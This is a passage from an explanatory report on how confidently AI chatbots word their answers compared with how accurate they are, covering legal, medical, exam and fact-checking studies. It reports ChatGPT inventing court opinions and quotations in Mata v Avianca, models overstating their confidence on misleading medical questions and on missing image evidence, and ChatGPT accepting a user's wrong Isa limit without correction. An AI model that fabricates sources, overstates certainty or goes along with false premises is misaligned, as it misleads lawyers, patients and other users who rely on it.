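Readers sensibly gave lower estimates when the text sounded less sure. But they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, even though the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the answer alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" did not indicate that the model was sure.

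Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of honest wording by keeping only those responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better, though the models' own confidence generally remained the better guide. This was a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously, so the real benefit could be larger.

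Better judgments about the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise participants' accuracy. They could use only the model's response and their own knowledge, so a warning that an answer was doubtful gave them little help in finding a better one.

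Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations sounded surer than the token probabilities warranted. Human raters prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may reward persuasive ones. Alternatively, once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The second reason fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that one-sided reasoning made a model overconfident, but Steyvers and colleagues tested neither.

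### Invented cases in court

Lawyers can check a model's answer by searching for any published case in a legal database. The first well-known example of lawyers failing to do so came in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. According to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight from El Salvador to New York.

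According to Midpage's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, one of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it produced judicial opinions that did not exist, with citations and quotations. On 1 March 2023, another of his lawyers, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed a document that relied on these opinions, without meaningfully checking them. Two weeks later, Avianca pointed out that it could not find several of the cases, and in April the court raised the same problem. LoDuca then filed excerpts from the opinions, but these were also invented.

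The judge, P. Kevin Castel, opened his order by saying there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". According to *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (Ambrogi, 2023), he wrote that he might not have punished the lawyers if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. They did not begin to admit it until 25 May, and Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they also had to write to each judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed one of the six opinions.

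A legal citation gives the parties' names, a volume, a page, a court and a year, whether the case is real or invented, so the lawyers could not have detected the problem by reading more carefully. But citations are among the easiest claims to check. Inexperience with ChatGPT can explain only the first filing, because by the time LoDuca filed the excerpts, both the airline and the court had told the lawyers that they could not find the cases.

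### A count without a denominator

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The number of recorded court cases involving AI-fabricated content has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries around May 2025. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 on 4 June 2026, and Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The total rose by about five cases a day between those two dates.

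These figures don't show that chatbots are inventing more cases per filing, or that lawyers are getting more careless. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings in one year and courts find an invented case in 1% of them, which leads to 100 decisions. If lawyers use AI for 100,000 filings the next year and the rate falls to 0.5%, there will be 500 decisions, even though each filing is half as likely to lead to one. The count could also rise because judges and opposing lawyers now check citations more often. Comparing countries or chatbots by this count would require knowing how much lawyers use AI in each country and which chatbots they use.

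The count does give a rough minimum, because it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that courts dealt with without a written decision. It also shows that the problem continued for more than three years after *Mata*, despite the publicity. In a case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

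The number of cases doesn't measure the harm either. The same judge granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Invented cases also harm people other than the lawyers who cite them. New York judge Linda Kevins warned in January 2026 that they waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and may damage the reputations of the judges falsely named as having written them.

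To estimate an error rate, researchers have to record right answers as well as wrong ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The tools look up documents before answering, but this did not eliminate hallucinations. These rates cover only the tools' answers and don't measure how many errors lawyers catch before filing documents.

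Knowing the total number of answers also lets researchers compare systems. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers to common questions about the US midterm elections. Accuracy differed substantially between AI platforms, and there were significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. Researchers could not have found either difference from a list of voters who had complained about wrong answers.

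### Medical questions with misleading clues

A doctor can't check a model's diagnosis by looking it up, as a lawyer can with a case. It therefore matters more in medicine whether the model's confidence falls on questions it can't answer reliably.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. The questions exploit the *Einstellung* effect, in which a familiar method stops people from seeing that it doesn't fit the problem. One question describes a patient taking a drug that prevents blood clots. Medical texts often link such drugs to bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain. GPT-4o nevertheless cited an abnormal recording of brain activity as a reason that bleeding inside the skull was possible. In another question, about measuring blood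 pressure on an amputated limb, o1 proposed using the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each), and o1 (48%). Most of the others scored below 50%, and several did no better than guessing. All the models date from around the end of 2024 or earlier.

Kim and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and counting how often the answers agreed. By this measure, all four of the best models were overconfident. Smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral, were even more overconfident and less accurate. So the models often repeated the same wrong answer, as the models in Yax and colleagues' study did with false beliefs. They did not ask the models how sure they were, so we can't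 tell from this result what a user would have read.

The score of 50% is evidence that a model can do well on standard medical exams and still follow a familiar pattern when one detail rules it out. It is not an estimate of how often those models would be wrong in a clinic, because the questions were written to mislead them. Newer systems are much stronger in general (Microsoft's MAI-DxO far outscored physicians on difficult published cases), but difficult cases don't necessarily contain misleading clues.

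### Confidence without the image

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, tested what happens when a model loses most of the evidence. They used 58 microscope images of breast tissue, 26 malignant and 32 benign. Each image had a matching "mask", a black-and-white map of where some of the cell nuclei are, which leaves out texture and the surrounding tissue.

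Six models from March 2026 classified each case five times from the image, five from the map and five from both. They were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.3. Each model had to answer "malignant" or "benign" and give its confidence from 0 to 100.

| What the models saw | Accuracy | Average confidence | Extra confidence when right | Cases with differing answers |
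|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 69.4% | 79.8 | +5.6 | 40.5% |
| Map only | 49.6% | 67.6 | −0.8 | 76.4% |
| Image and map | 68.0% | 79.5 | +5.0 | 53.7% |

With only the map, the models were about as accurate as a coin flip, and would have done better by always answering "benign", which is right 55.2% of the time. If we read the confidence scale as a probability, they should have reported about 50, but they averaged 67.6, with individual models ranging from about 55 to 81. They were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

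Güler and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence was independent of their accuracy, which is true within the map-only cases but too strong overall. When the models lost the image, their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points and their confidence by 12 points, so their confidence did reflect the missing evidence, though not enough. The last column suggests that changes in the answer were a better signal of uncertainty. With only the map, the models gave differing answers to the same case about three-quarters of the time. Users would often have seen the answer change if they had asked several times, but after asking once they would have seen only a single label with a fairly high confidence score.

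The prompt did not allow the models to decline, so the experiment can't show whether they would have asked for the image. The averages also combine very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.3% of the time with the image and 50.3% with the map, while Grok 4.2 was close to chance in every condition. Gemini's score with the image may not reflect skill at reading biopsies, because the images have been public for years and could have been in its training data.

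### Stated confidence on medical exams

Models from 2025 look considerably better on ordinary medical exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then asked how certain they were of each answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025. The last column of the table shows the calibration error each model would have had if it had claimed certainty every time, which equals its share of wrong answers.

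| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

These errors are small mainly because the models were usually right. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, but its confidence was barely better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty on every question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-nano beat that baseline by the most. Boie and colleagues did not publish an AUROC, so we can't tell how well any model's confidence would have helped a doctor pick out the wrong answers.

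Calibration also varied by subject. The average error across six models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. These figures are imprecise because each specialty had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that reported 90% confidence on every question would show an error of about 0.02 by chance. Chance is less likely to explain a threefold difference in the six-model average, so a model's overall calibration can be a poor guide to its reliability in one field.

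An earlier study, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025), did measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether they were right or wrong. The AUROC of stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.51 for the smallest model to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token confidence, which is based on the probability a model assigns to its answer, had AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87.

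GPT-4o's answers with the highest token confidence were right 98% of the time, and the rest were right 66% of the time. A doctor who could see which group an answer belonged to would know which answers to check. The gap in accuracy is probably a little smaller on new questions, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions they tested it on. It may be much smaller in reasoning models, whose final token probabilities tend to be close to 100% after a long argument. Ordinary chatbot users don't see these probabilities.

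### Answers that change from day to day

Few people have a reason to ask a chatbot the same question twice if the first answer sounds certain. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In October 2026 it published its first results, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, based on the chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions. The questions included simple factual queries and contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

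Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims connected with the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, however, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving what had been a coherent answer. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, also found high levels of inconsistency when it tested models on questions about public services.

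A chatbot's answer may change for a good reason, such as new facts or a better source. But if it is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday without such a reason, someone who saw only Sunday's answer had no way to tell it was wrong. As with the breast-tissue maps, the uncertainty shows up in the differences between answers, not in their wording.

Asking again doesn't help when a chatbot makes the same mistake every day, and some of the other weaknesses described in the Full Fact report could be of this kind. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. Several also gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An answer that is right for England can mislead someone in Scotland if it doesn't mention that the rules differ.

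A chatbot can also carry over a mistake from the question. In a test for *Can you trust AI?*, the consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT a question that gave the annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account, as £25,000. The limit is £20,000, but ChatGPT gave its advice without pointing this out. A client who knew the limit would think a financial adviser who missed the error was incompetent, but one who didn't know it would probably find the advice helpful.

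### Missing evidence, misleading wording and no check

When a confident answer does harm, usually the model lacked the evidence for a right answer or failed to use it, the wording gave no sign of this, and nobody checked. These three failures have different remedies, and reducing one can hide an increase in another. They are easy to confuse because they occur together, as they did in *Mata*.

For example, suppose a chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and clearly warns users about 5 of those errors. If users check 80% of the answers without a warning, 3 errors get through. A better chatbot gets only 8 wrong and warns about 2. If users trust it more and check only half of the answers without a warning, 3 errors still get through, and if they check a quarter, 4.5 do. None of these studies measured whether people check less as models improve, so this is only a possibility. Still, a falling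 error rate alone is not enough to show that relying on chatbots is getting safer.

Missing evidence explains most of the errors with the breast-tissue maps, since the same models did much better when given the image. Supplying evidence can therefore reduce errors, but it doesn't prevent them all. Legal research tools still hallucinated when they could search for documents, and the models Kim and colleagues tested failed to use the decisive detail in the question.

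Misleading wording is the failure that fluency makes worse. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Bentegeac and colleagues, the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but it did not reach the reader. Developers could partly fix this by matching the wording to the model's best internal signal of confidence, or by telling users when the model gives different answers to the same question. Users can't easily fix it themselves, because asking for a confidence rating often produces a high number whether or not the answer is right, and telling a model that an error would have serious consequences has had little effect in many experiments. Better wording also can't reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently and with high internal confidence.

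Checking is the only one of the three that courts can directly require. UNC Law Library describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can meet this requirement even with an unreliable AI tool, because a legal database shows whether a case exists. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a biopsy result has no such database, so whether the answer expresses doubt may determine whether they call a doctor.
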